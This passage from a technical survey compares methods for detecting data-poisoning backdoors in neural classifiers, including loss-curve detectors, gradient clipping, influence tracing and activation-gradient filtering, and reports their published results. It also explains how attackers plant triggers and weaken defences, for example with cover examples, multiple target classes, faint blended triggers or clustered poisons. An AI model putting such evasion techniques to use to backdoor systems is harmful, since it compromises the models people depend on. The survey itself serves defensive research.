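Using more than one target class also slows the model's learning of the poison. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) varies the number of target classes, X, and compares the losses in the early epochs. The poisoned loss dropped rapidly only when X was 1. Its lead over the clean loss shrank as X grew, and with ten target classes the poisoned loss was higher than the clean loss. When different kinds of image have different target labels, the network needs to recognize what the picture shows as well as detect the white square, so it can hardly finish learning the poison before it has learned the ordinary classes.

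In 2021, Li and colleagues considered an attacker who keeps the loss on poisoned examples high, but they knew of no way to do this without control over the training procedure. Cover examples and multiple target classes don't require this control, because both are changes to the data.

Early learning sometimes separates poisoned from clean examples only partially. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that adds a second branch to the network to absorb whatever the model learns quickly, so that the main network doesn't learn the backdoor. With 1% BadNets or Blend poison, the branch absorbed most of the backdoor but also some easily learned clean data, and the main network became less accurate on clean images. This result and the low attack success rates in Li and colleagues' 1% tests suggest that a defence can prevent or remove a simple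 backdoor even when early learning doesn't fully separate poisoned from clean images.

### Early loss on graphs

At test time, an image classifier processes each photograph separately, so one photograph can affect another's loss only through the shared weights. In graph data, linked examples also affect each other's loss directly. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper, each link is a citation, and a classifier predicts each paper's topic. Graph neural networks make this prediction using message passing, repeatedly mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can plant a backdoor by giving some papers the target label and either attaching a few extra nodes to them or altering their features.

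*XGBD* (Guan, Du and Liu, 2023) based its detection of backdoors in graphs on the early loss drop already known from images and text. *LoSplit* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how the loss develops when an attacker poisons individual nodes. Under both kinds of attack, the poisoned nodes reached a low loss early, as in images. The early drop then spread gradually to nearby clean nodes, until the two groups' losses overlapped heavily.

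Message passing spreads low loss from poisoned nodes to their clean neighbours. Suppose a network averages each node's vector with those of its neighbours, and a clean node has four neighbours, two of them poisoned. Two fifths of the clean node's vector then comes from poisoned nodes. If its correct label is the target class, a weight change that lowers the loss of its poisoned neighbours will tend to lower its own loss too. A defender who waits too long will therefore flag clean nodes because they are close to poisoned ones.

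Jin and colleagues deal with this in two ways. The first is to widen the early gap by training with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the label and the prediction in the usual formula. The resulting loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the label. Ordinary cross-entropy has the largest gradients on the examples that the model fits worst, which helps slow examples catch up. The gradient of reverse cross-entropy with respect to the label's score is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is small at p = 0.1 and largest at p = 0.5. Examples that start to improve early therefore gain a further lead.

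LoSplit uses the data to choose when to measure loss. It first identifies the likely target class, whose nodes split into smaller groups by loss. It then picks the early epoch at which the losses diverge most and fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves, to separate the nodes learned quickly from the rest. To remove the backdoor, it gives the flagged nodes random labels and uses gradient ascent to push them away from the target label. Jin and colleagues found that the defence became significantly weaker when they left out the reverse cross-entropy, the choice of epoch or the final unlearning step.

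LoSplit does not have to flag a fixed share of the data, so it can leave a clean dataset nearly untouched. On graphs without poison, its false positive rate was close to zero, and the network's accuracy was almost the same as without the defence.

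## Whole loss curves over training

LoSplit searches for the one epoch at which poisoned and clean losses differ most. A defender can instead keep the losses from many epochs and check whether an example's whole loss trajectory is unusual. The defender then doesn't have to guess whether the model learns the poison first or last, because an unusually fast or slow fall in loss counts as suspicious.

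Telltale, the detector from Gao and colleagues, compares the loss trajectories of training examples with each other and needs no trusted data. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) introduces BaDLoss, which compares each trajectory with those of 250 images known to be clean. Telltale uses the last epochs of training, while BaDLoss uses the first 30%.

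### How Telltale sorts the curves

The defender trains a model in the ordinary way and records every example's loss at each epoch. Training continues for a set number of epochs after convergence, the point at which the loss on a separate validation set stops changing much between epochs. Telltale uses only the losses from these later epochs. In a 120-epoch run on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch, these were epochs 93 to 120, which gave 28 losses per image.

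Telltale next uses an LSTM (long short-term memory) encoder to compress each shortened trajectory into a short vector. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one value at a time and keeps a memory of earlier values. Telltale trains the encoder together with a decoder that rebuilds the trajectory from the vector, then keeps only the encoder. Random fluctuations are hard to fit into a short vector, so the encoder should drop some of the noise. It may also put different datasets on a common scale, since the values in an LSTM's output state lie between −1 and 1 however large the losses are.

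Telltale then applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence of n numbers x₀, …, xₙ₋₁ as a sum of waves:

X_k = Σ_j x_j · e^(−2πi·jk/n)

Each X_k is a complex number. Its amplitude gives the strength of the wave with k cycles over the sequence, and its phase gives the wave's position. Three invented four-epoch loss curves show why this could help.

| Losses | Amplitude at k = 0 | at k = 1 | at k = 2 | Phase at k = 2 |
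|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.10, 0.02, 0.10, 0.02 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 | 0° |
| 0.02, 0.10, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 | 180° |

The losses of the second and third images fluctuate by the same amount, but one rises when the other falls. Compared epoch by epoch, they are 0.16 apart, while each is 0.08 from the steady image. Their amplitudes are identical, so comparing amplitudes groups them together and separates them from the steady image. Gao and colleagues found that amplitudes alone separated most poisoned images from clean ones on a two-dimensional map. Phases alone did worse, and using both did best.

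The illustration fits Telltale only loosely, because Telltale transforms the encoder's vector, not the losses. Positions in that vector need not correspond to epochs, which weakens the time-series analogy that Gao and colleagues use to justify the transform. The better argument is that detection gets much worse without the transform.

The last step groups the results with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not require the number of clusters in advance. It counts the neighbours within a fixed radius of each point. Points with at least four neighbours are cores, and cores within that radius of each other belong to the same cluster. Points that are not within the radius of any core are outliers. A clean dataset may form just one cluster. Gao and colleagues describe poisoned examples both as a second cluster and as outliers.

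Unlike DBSCAN, k-means and hierarchical clustering require the defender to choose the number of clusters. When Gao and colleagues set it to two, k-means caught 97.12% of the poisoned examples in a CIFAR-10 set, but it also flagged 50.97% of a clean set. Hierarchical clustering flagged 42.84% of the clean set. DBSCAN flagged 1.24%, or about 620 images, so a clean dataset does not quite form a single cluster.

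### What Telltale caught

Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on several kinds of data. "Caught" in the table is the true positive rate.

| Data | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | ISSBA | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% |
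| CIFAR-10 | Patch, source-specific | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| Spoken commands | A cough | 3% | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits | A burst of noise | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews | A misspelled word | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| Short texts in six classes | The word "Do" at the start | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Faces labeled with age | White square | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

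The last row is a regression task, in which the network estimates a person's age in years and the attacker relabels faces with a white square as 50. There are no classes, so a detector that compares images with the same label can't be used. Telltale still can, because it needs only the loss of each training example. The training set held only 4,113 faces, so the perfect score is based on about 41 poisoned ones.

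Telltale's true positive rate hardly changed with the poisoning rate. With BadNets on a VGG16, it detected 98.30% of the poisoned examples at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 99.45% at 5%. It also detected 98.65% in a source-specific attack on ImageNet with 1,000 classes, where Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an existing network for 30 epochs.

The Narcissus result matters most for using whole loss curves, because that attack violates the assumption that poisoned examples have low loss. Telltale caught 24 of the 25 poisoned images, but it also flagged 0.61% of the other 49,975 images, or about 305 clean ones, so only about 7% of the flagged images were poisoned.

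The source-specific attack on CIFAR-10, another hard case, relabeled triggered airplanes as automobiles and included 1,000 cover examples. Telltale flagged only about 150 clean images. If that count includes cover examples, Telltale did not flag at least 85% of them, even though they contained the trigger. This suggests that the late curves reflect how the model handles an image together with its label, not merely whether the image contains a white square.

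Telltale missed 67 WaNet images and 14 ISSBA images. Gao and colleagues argue that the missed images had no backdoor effect, because the trained model did not assign 40 of the WaNet images and 9 of the ISSBA images to the target class. The model did assign the other 27 WaNet images and 5 ISSBA images to that class. The tests measured how much poison Telltale found, but not whether a new model trained on the remaining data would still respond to the trigger.

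The model misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale wrongly flagged in the WaNet and ISSBA tests. These misclassified images are probably difficult or mislabeled, so their losses late in training are unusual even without an attack.

### Why late epochs can help

Telltale discards the early losses, and keeping them made detection worse. When Gao and colleagues used the full trajectory, the true positive rate fell from 99.90% to 90.21% for BadNets, from about 97% to 88.95% for the source-specific backdoor, and from 96.00% to 84.00% for Narcissus. False positive rates rose to between 2.13% and 4.34%. Discarding the early losses still seems odd, because Li and colleagues found the clearest gap between the average losses of poisoned and clean examples in the first few epochs.

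Early losses are large and differ widely between clean images, so they can dominate any measure of distance between curves. In the invented table of the frog and the truck, the epoch 1 losses of 1.20 and 2.10 add 0.81 to the squared distance, while a steady gap of 0.02 over 28 late epochs adds only about 0.011. An encoder trained to reconstruct full trajectories probably has the same bias, because most of its possible error lies in the large early values.

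A series of late losses also holds more information than a single loss. Single losses overlap too much between clean and poisoned images to separate them reliably. Suppose each late loss has random noise of about 0.05. A gap of 0.02 between clean and poisoned images would be undetectable in one epoch, but averaging over 28 epochs would reduce the noise to about 0.009 if the fluctuations were independent. Real fluctuations are not fully independent, so the reduction would be smaller.

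Early loss also depends on whether the model finishes learning the clean task or the trigger first, which varies between attacks. By convergence, the model has fitted both, and the late losses show how securely it fits each image. Early epochs may still be useful. The comparison covered only full and late trajectories, not early epochs alone, and a method that rescaled each epoch might use them better.

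The other steps matter even more. Gao and colleagues removed them in turn, testing against a 1% poisoning attack on CIFAR-10 with a trigger that works on every class.

| Version of Telltale | Caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the LSTM encoder | 85.17% | 35.30% |
| Without the Fourier transform | 83.30% | 40.10% |
| Without either | 68.50% | 47.12% |

The last version works only modestly better than flagging half the dataset at random, so the late curves do not separate clearly into two groups on their own. Because a Fourier transform is reversible and adds no information, its benefit must come from changing the distances between points.

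Those distances matter because DBSCAN uses a fixed radius. Gao and colleagues set it to 5 and the minimum number of neighbours to 4, values they attribute to the paper that introduced the algorithm. A suitable radius depends on the scale of the data, so if they kept it at 5 when they removed a step, a poorly suited radius may have caused some of the damage. The good results on sound, text and faces suggest that the full method is less fragile, but a defender with new data and no known poison would have little way to check the radius.

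### When different attacks depart from clean data

Liu and colleagues offer some indirect support for looking beyond the first epochs. They tracked the mutual information between the network's last hidden layer and the input image, and between that layer and the network's prediction. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. They divided training into four phases: early learning; a transition, when information about the image peaks; compression, when the network discards details it does not need; and convergence.

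With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attacks behaved differently across these phases. BadNets images kept more information about the input than clean images did, even at the end of training, perhaps because the network encoded both the patch and the original object. Blend images kept less from the start and almost none at convergence. WaNet images lost information only during compression, which fits their late separation into a cluster. In a label-consistent (clean-label) attack, the poisoned images were scattered among the clean clusters at first and later merged into the target class.

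The pattern also depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, the information in WaNet images fell rapidly to nearly zero, and the target class as a whole ended up almost indistinguishable from the other classes. A defender who inspects only one preset epoch could therefore miss an attack that would be detectable at that epoch if the poisoning rate were higher.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a "stealth score", the average gap between the target class and the clean classes over the phases. A lower score means a better-hidden attack. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, BadNets had the lowest score of six attacks, 0.28, even though its patch is easy to see. FTrojan, whose trigger is invisible to people, had the highest, 0.55. However, Telltale detected BadNets more reliably than any other attack on CIFAR-10, so an attack that is well hidden by one measure may not be by another.

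The study's score can't be used as a detector because computing it requires knowing in advance which images are poisoned. The study also measures mutual information rather than loss, so the late change in WaNet images makes Telltale's use of late epochs more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

### Comparing curves with known clean images

BaDLoss needs a reserved clean set but no clustering. Alex and colleagues put 250 trusted images into the training set, train for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10, and measure the loss of every image at the end of each epoch. They skip any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the recent average, because several attacks at once can make the loss spike.

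Each image's losses form a vector s. BaDLoss finds the 50 trusted images with the closest vectors and calculates

score = Σ ln(‖s − s_g‖ + 10⁻⁸)

where g runs over those 50 images and ‖s − s_g‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. Using only the nearest 50 allows for variety among clean images. A plain airplane against the sky needs to resemble other easy images, not the average photograph.

Unlike a low-loss rule, this score treats fast and slow learning alike. Over the first five epochs of the invented table, the loss curve of the frog with the white square is about 1.8 away from that of the clean truck. An image with losses of 3.00, 2.48, 1.15, 1.86 and 0.60 has a curve exactly as far from the truck's, but in the opposite direction. If the truck were a typical trusted image, BaDLoss would score the other two images as equally suspicious, while Anti-Backdoor Learning would flag only the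 frog.

Average curves on CIFAR-10 support this choice, because models learned some attacks faster than clean data and others more slowly. With the Narcissus attack, the poisoned loss was higher than the clean loss until about epoch 10 and lower afterwards. Gao and colleagues found that the poisoned loss stayed higher throughout, but they used a smaller network and trained it on batches of four images. The same attack can therefore produce different curves under different training setups, which is a reason to compare each image with trusted images from the same run.

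Alex and colleagues found that a random-noise overlay was hard to learn at low poisoning rates and easy at high ones, as expected from the logistic regression example. They acknowledge that BaDLoss may perform poorly at an intermediate rate, where the poisoned and clean loss curves match.

### Several attackers at once

A dataset collected from the internet could contain poison from several independent attackers. Alex and colleagues simulated this by applying seven attacks to CIFAR-10, poisoning about 8% of the dataset in total. A ResNet-50 trained on it learned all seven attacks to some degree and still classified 91.76% of clean test images correctly.

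The attacks also affected one another. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 1% of the time when used alone and 93% when used alongside the other attacks. Testing attacks one at a time can therefore underestimate a weak attack.

BaDLoss removes the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. The table compares attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after BaDLoss with those after a simplified form of Anti-Backdoor Learning, which deletes the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrains. Alex and colleagues replaced the original unlearning step with deletion because unlearning was unstable in their tests.

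| Attack | No defence | Delete lowest-loss 15% | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.58% | 94.00% | 1.71% |
| Single pixel | 34.97% | 71.29% | 0.92% |
| Random-noise overlay | 99.27% | 99.14% | 6.16% |
| Dimple-pattern overlay | 96.74% | 99.90% | 4.29% |
| SIG (stripes) | 45.36% | 62.86% | 33.52% |
| Narcissus | 99.93% | 4.99% | 7.81% |
| Frequency pattern | 99.98% | 14.92% | 1.44% |
| **Average** | 81.12% | 63.87% | 7.98% |
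| **Accuracy on clean images** | 91.76% | 90.73% | 88.43% |

Deleting low-loss images worked against Narcissus and the frequency pattern but did little or nothing against the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suggest that images from one quickly learned attack can fill the bottom of the loss ranking, so that images from other attacks are not deleted. BaDLoss made every attack less successful, though SIG still worked on a third of the images.

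BaDLoss lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. It deleted about 20,000 images, at least 16,000 of them clean, since the dataset held only about 4,000 poisoned ones. A second set of results from the same paper shows that deleting fewer images did not work.

| Share deleted | Average attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.24% | 91.33% |
| 20% | 60.24% | 90.95% |
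| 30% | 33.25% | 89.88% |
| 40% | 11.35% | 88.43% |
| 50% | 6.39% | 85.75% |

The average at 40% is 11.35% here and 7.98% in the main results, almost entirely because the random-noise overlay succeeded 29.69% of the time here and 6.16% there. Either way, a good ranking would have put most of the poisoned images in the top 10%, but deleting that portion had no effect. Many clean images evidently have stranger loss curves than the poisoned ones. BaDLoss is useful for training a safer model, but much less useful for identifying the poisoned images.

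Alex and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after seeing these CIFAR-10 results, but a real defender cannot measure attack success without knowing the triggers. The tests on other datasets are fairer because the researchers kept this threshold fixed. The average attack success rate fell from 89.24% to 10.29% on GTSRB and from 72.81% to 19.17% on Imagenette, a set of about 9,500 photographs. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, it fell from 88.57% to 15.61%, and clean accuracy dropped by 3.5 points. About 3,400 ImageNet images (0.28%) were poisoned, but BaDLoss deleted roughly 480,000.

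On GTSRB, BaDLoss also rejected a larger share of the clean images in rare classes, 52.5% in the rarest tenth of classes compared with 25.5% in the most common tenth. This is probably because the network learns rare signs more erratically. Losing these images barely changes overall accuracy, but a driver might need the model to recognise an uncommon warning sign. Alex and colleagues suggest including trusted images from every class but did not test this.

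### What the curves cost

Storing losses takes little space. Alex and colleagues needed 18 million numbers, or 72 megabytes, for 15 epochs on ImageNet. The training run that produces the losses adds more overhead. BaDLoss requires 30% of a normal run before the final model's training can begin, plus an extra pass through the data after each epoch to measure all losses with the same weights. Alex and colleagues estimate that a pass that only computes outputs takes about a third as much computation as an epoch of training.

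Telltale cannot stop training early because it needs the losses from epochs after convergence. Its CIFAR-10 runs lasted 120 epochs for most attacks and 400 for Narcissus, where it used only the last 23. A data company that sells the same cleaned dataset to many customers could spread the cost of this training across them. But if a model trains for only one or two epochs, each example has too few losses to form a curve unless the defender repeatedly pauses training to measure the loss on the whole dataset.

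## Gradient size and direction

A loss trajectory shows how badly the model fits an example at each epoch, but not how the example changes the weights. The per-example gradient, meaning the gradient of one image's loss, contains that information. Its length measures how strongly the image changes the weights, and its direction determines which weights change, which way, and in what proportion. The length adds little information beyond the loss, as the last layer's gradient shows.

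### The output-layer gradient

A classifier's last layer gives each class k a score z_k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j), and the loss is −ln p_y, where y is the label. Differentiating the loss with respect to each score gives

∂loss/∂z_k = p_k − t_k

where t_k is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. The vector t is the one-hot label, so the gradient at the output is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. The table works this out for an invented classifier with three classes. All four images have the label "airplane".

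| Image | Probabilities (airplane, frog, truck) | Loss | Output gradient | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog with white square, early | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 1.61 | −0.80, 0.70, 0.10 | 1.07 |
| Truck with white square, early | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 1.61 | −0.80, 0.10, 0.70 | 1.07 |
| Clean airplane that resembles a truck, early | 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 1.61 | −0.80, 0.10, 0.70 | 1.07 |
| Frog with white square, once fitted | 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | 0.02 | −0.02, 0.015, 0.005 | 0.03 |

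As the model fits the frog, the frog's loss and output gradient shrink together. With three classes, the gradient's length is between 1.22 and 1.41 times (1 − p_y), depending on how the remaining probability is spread, so the loss nearly determines it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, prove that for a model with a single output and a standard loss, a lower loss means a smaller output gradient. With more classes, this order can change slightly, but a defender who sorts images by the length of the output gradient will still get nearly the same list as one who sorts by loss.

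Two examples with the same loss can have gradients that point in different directions. The frog and the truck with white squares have the same loss, but one pushes the model away from "frog" and the other away from "truck". The direction of the output gradient alone doesn't expose poison, because the clean airplane in the third row has the same output gradient as the poisoned truck. A defender has to look at earlier layers of the network to tell those two apart.

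The gradient for the last layer's weights contains the product of each entry of the output gradient with each entry of the image's latent representation. The cosine similarity between two such gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, is therefore the similarity of the output gradients times the similarity of the representations. Suppose the representations of two poisoned trucks have a similarity of 0.9, because the network has begun to respond to the white square, and those of a poisoned truck and the clean airplane have a similarity of 0.5. If all three output gradients match, the weight gradients have the same similarities, 0.9 for the two trucks and 0.5 for the truck and the airplane. This difference may not exist if the network doesn't yet respond to the square.

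### Clipping large gradients

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared the average gradients of poisoned and clean examples at each epoch. In one test, they trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. They then added poisoned images, equal to 1% of the data, each with a white square in the corner and the label "coat", and trained for 20 more epochs. The poisoned gradients were much larger than the clean ones at first, but the differences in size and direction had faded by the end.

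They conclude that poisoned examples generally have larger gradients, but the white-square test favored that result. The network had already fitted the clean images before it saw any poison, so only the poisoned images had much loss left. Hammoudeh and Lowd found the opposite when they trained from scratch on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and airplanes, with 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane" as poison. For much of training, the zeros' losses and gradients were several orders of magnitude smaller than the photographs'. The output-layer formula predicts both results, since poison has large gradients before the model fits it and small ones afterward.

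Gradient shaping, the defence that Hong and colleagues propose, doesn't flag anything. It limits every example's gradient during training and needs no trusted data. They implemented it with DP-SGD, a training method designed to protect the privacy of training data. DP-SGD shortens any per-example gradient g that is longer than a limit C,

g → g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

and adds random noise before updating the weights.

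Clipping gradients and adding a little noise worked best against a single poisoned example. In one attack on a model trained on shopping records, the attacker added one altered record to the data for a second round of training. The attack succeeded 46.6% of the time without the defence and 9.0% with it. In a case that Hong and colleagues examined closely, the poisoned gradient averaged 7.5 times the size of the clean ones without the defence and 1.1 times with it.

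An attacker who could add several records still succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping limit, but needed about five records on average instead of one. Clipping limits the size of each gradient, but gradients that point the same way still add up. Adding enough noise to cut the success rate to 7% also reduced the model's accuracy by about three quarters. Hong and colleagues did not test the defence against their white-square backdoor. A backdoor with 500 poisoned images is much more like the attack with several records than the attack with one, so clipping alone would probably do little against it.

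### Dropping isolated examples

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduces EPIC, a method that uses both the direction and the size of gradients to decide which training examples to drop. EPIC computes gradients repeatedly during training and needs no clean data. It mainly targets attacks that use no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular test image.

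In Gradient Matching, the main attack that Yang and colleagues tested, the attacker changes 500 CIFAR-10 images by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels and leaves their labels correct. The attacker tunes these changes until the images' average gradient resembles the gradient that a chosen test photograph would produce with the wrong label. The smallest group of poisoned images they found that still made the attack work was 8% of the total, or about 40. Each of the 40 starts as a different photograph, and its gradient moves towards the target's along a different path, so after a few epochs its gradient resembles neither those of its class nor those of the other poisoned images.

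EPIC looks for examples whose gradients are isolated from others in their class. After a warm-up of 10 to 30 epochs, it picks a set of representative examples in each class, called medoids, so that every example has a gradient close to some medoid's. It then assigns each example to its nearest medoid and deletes any medoid with no other examples assigned to it. For example, if a class had four gradients on a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, and EPIC picked two medoids, it would pick the examples at 0.1 and 5 and delete the one at 5. EPIC repeats this process every few epochs as training continues.

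The attack success rate of Gradient Matching fell from 45% to 1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. Deleting the images with the highest loss or lowest confidence worked worse, because it removed more clean images and left many of the harmful ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, DP-SGD also cut the attack's success rate, to 2%, but left the model only 80.7% accurate.

EPIC deletes examples whose gradients have no neighbours. The assumption that poisoned examples are isolated in this way is wrong for backdoors, because poisoned images that share a white square tend to have many neighbours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could beat EPIC by making the poisoned examples cluster, though they expect this to be difficult for the attacks they studied. An ordinary patch may make the examples cluster without any effort from the attacker. The only backdoor Yang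 and colleagues tested was Sleeper Agent, which is unusual because it uses gradient matching to keep its trigger out of the training images. EPIC cut the attack's success rate from 78.5% to 11.6%.

Because computing full gradients would be slow, EPIC uses only the gradient at the last layer's input. This gradient depends on an image only through the image's output gradient, so EPIC could not distinguish the poisoned truck from the clean airplane in the table, which have the same output gradient.

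### Tracing a prediction back to its training data

Hammoudeh and Lowd start from a suspicious prediction and ask which training examples caused it. An existing method, TracInCP, saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. At each checkpoint, it takes the dot product of a training example's gradient and the test input's gradient, then it adds up the results across checkpoints. A large total means training on the example repeatedly moved the weights in a direction that favored the prediction.

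A dot product grows with the lengths of the gradients, so it can understate the influence of poisoned examples that the model has already fitted, whose gradients are very short. Suppose the fitted frog's gradient, of length 0.03, points in exactly the same direction as the gradient of a test image with a white square. Suppose also that a clean but confusing airplane has a gradient of length 1.07 and a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to the test gradient. If the test gradient has length 1, the frog scores 0.03 and the airplane 0.11, so the clean image appears more than three times as influential. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty.

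They remove it by dividing each gradient by its length. For a training example i and a test input, their score, GAS, is in essence

GAS = Σ_c η_c · cos(g_i, g_test)

where c runs over the checkpoints and η_c is the learning rate at each. The frog now scores ten times as high as the airplane at any one checkpoint.

In the experiment with handwritten zeros, the trained networks always labeled new zeros "airplane", so the 150 planted zeros clearly caused those predictions. None of the existing methods consistently put the planted zeros among the five most influential examples. After the correction, every method did, and GAS ranked them best. Methods that used only the final model generally did worse than those that used several checkpoints, because the poison may have almost no loss by the end of training. Hammoudeh and Lowd also report that GAS found up to 100% of the poisoned examples with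 no false positives in attacks on images, text and speech.

GAS needs no clean data, but it needs a test input that the attack affects. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore pair it with a search for test inputs on which unusually many training examples have a very strong influence. Finding one affected input is usually enough to identify the poison and disable the attack on almost all the others. A data company that inspects a dataset before anyone has used the trigger has no such input, so GAS is better suited to investigating an attack afterward than to screening data beforehand.

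### Activation gradients

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, avoid short gradients in another way. Their method, AGPD, differentiates the score of the label, z_y, instead of the loss. It takes the derivative with respect to the activations, the numbers that a layer outputs, and not with respect to the weights. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers for each of its channels, and AGPD averages the derivative over each grid:

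g(x) = average over grid positions of ∂z_y/∂h

where h stands for the layer's activations for image x. This leaves one number per channel. Because the factor p − t is missing, the gradient need not vanish when the model fits the image.

AGPD computes these gradients once, from a model that the defender has already trained on the suspect data. It relies on the fact that the network processes a real airplane and a frog with a white square differently, even though the network classifies both as "airplane". At the input to the final layer, ∂z_y/∂h equals that layer's weights for the label, so it is the same for every image with that label. Gradients at earlier layers can differ because different images activate different units. Yuan and colleagues found the clearest separation in the later intermediate layers.

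The defender also needs at least one trusted image per class as a reference. AGPD measures the angle between the reference's activation gradient and that of each training image with the same label. Yuan and colleagues call the distribution of these angles the gradient circular distribution. They observed that it is much more spread out for the target class than for other classes, and that within the target class the poisoned and clean images form two separate groups.

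#### Finding the target class

AGPD first scores the spread of each class. It finds the image whose gradient makes the largest angle with the reference and calculates

ρ = √( average of (cos θ_ref − cos θ_far)² )

where θ_ref is an image's angle to the reference and θ_far its angle to that farthest image. Consider an idealised class in which all clean gradients share one direction and all poisoned gradients share another, 60 degrees away. For a clean image the two cosines are 1 and 0.5, and for a poisoned one they are 0.5 and 1, so ρ is 0.5 whether the class contains 5 poisoned images or 500.

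Measuring a class's spread by its single farthest image probably helps AGPD at low poisoning rates, but one odd clean image can inflate the spread of a clean class. Yuan and colleagues offer a version that averages over the 200 farthest images instead. Against the Blend attack, this version made the target class stand out about five times as much.

AGPD scores each class by subtracting the median ρ of all classes from the class's own ρ, then dividing by 1.4826 times the median deviation from that median. If the median is 0.12, the median deviation is 0.02 and one class has a ρ of 0.60, its score is (0.60 − 0.12)/(1.4826 × 0.02), or about 16. AGPD uses the layer that gives the highest score and treats every class scoring above 7.4 as a target. If an attacker targets all ten classes, none of them stands out, so AGPD also treats any class with a ρ above 0.3 as a target. In the idealised case,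 a ρ of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

#### Filtering the target class

Within a target class, AGPD gives each image a closeness score

s = (1 − cos θ_far) / ((1 − cos θ_far) + (1 − cos θ_ref))

and removes images with a score below 0.05. An image 10 degrees from the farthest image and 80 degrees from the reference scores 0.02 and goes. One at 20 and 70 degrees scores 0.08 and stays for now. AGPD then finds the new farthest image and repeats the process until the class is empty.

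AGPD removes images in rounds and sets its stopping point afterwards, based on how the distribution of scores changed from round to round. The distribution keeps changing while poisoned images remain, settles once most of them are gone, and starts shifting again when AGPD begins to remove many clean images. AGPD flags only the images it had removed by the stable period in the middle.

#### Results by trigger and poisoning rate

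The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with ten trusted images per class. The poisoning rate was 5% for SIG and 10% for the other attacks. The last column is for Anti-Backdoor Learning, which, judging from the numbers, flagged the 5,000 images with the lowest loss.

| Attack | AGPD: caught | AGPD: false positive rate | Lowest loss: caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.1% | 0.03% | 89.7% |
| BadNets, all classes targeted | 97.3% | 0.02% | 2.5% |
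| Blend | 100.0% | 0.02% | 82.1% |
| SIG | 100% | 0.04% | 90.8% |
| ISSBA | 99.6% | 0.04% | 67.4% |
| WaNet | 97.8% | 0.31% | 18.9% |
| Dynamic | 88.3% | 1.13% | 0.2% |
| TaCT (source-specific) | 100% | 0.07% | 33.8% |

AGPD's advantage is largest on triggers that the model learns slowly, where early loss fails. However, Yuan and colleagues classify their versions of WaNet and Dynamic as attacks in which the attacker also controls training, so the results for those two attacks may not apply to an attacker who can only alter data.

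The white square was one of the harder attacks for AGPD to detect, although it was supposed to be the easy case. AGPD missed about 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images. If the attacker drew images evenly from all ten classes, about 500 of them were real airplanes, which the network could recognise without the square. That could explain both why AGPD missed about that many and why the missed images did little harm. When Yuan and colleagues trained a new model on the filtered data, the white-square attack succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The highest rate among the attacks they retested was 9.7%, for Dynamic.

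AGPD was also tested at poisoning rates from 10% down to 0.5%. At 0.5%, or 250 images, it still caught around 90% of the poison in most attacks, while two methods that inspect activations directly caught almost none. An attack like Narcissus poisons only 0.05% of the data, well below the lowest rate tested. With 25 poisoned images among 5,000 others in the class, the target class might still stand out, but the filtering step would have far fewer poisoned images to work from.

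AGPD's false positive rates understate how much of the target class's clean data it can delete. It deletes images only from classes it identifies as targets, so if it correctly finds one target class out of ten, it cannot wrongly flag more than about a tenth of all the clean data. On a VGG19 network, its false positive rate for BadNets was 6.9%. If all the false positives came from the target class, AGPD deleted more than 3,000 clean airplane images, well over half of the clean images in that class.

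A faint trigger can also keep AGPD from identifying the target class. Yuan and colleagues blended a weak pattern into images that already belonged to the target class, and the resulting backdoor worked 88% of the time. When AGPD used only the single farthest image, it did not identify the target class and detected no poisoned images, but it detected nearly all of them when it used the 200 farthest.

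### Computation and storage

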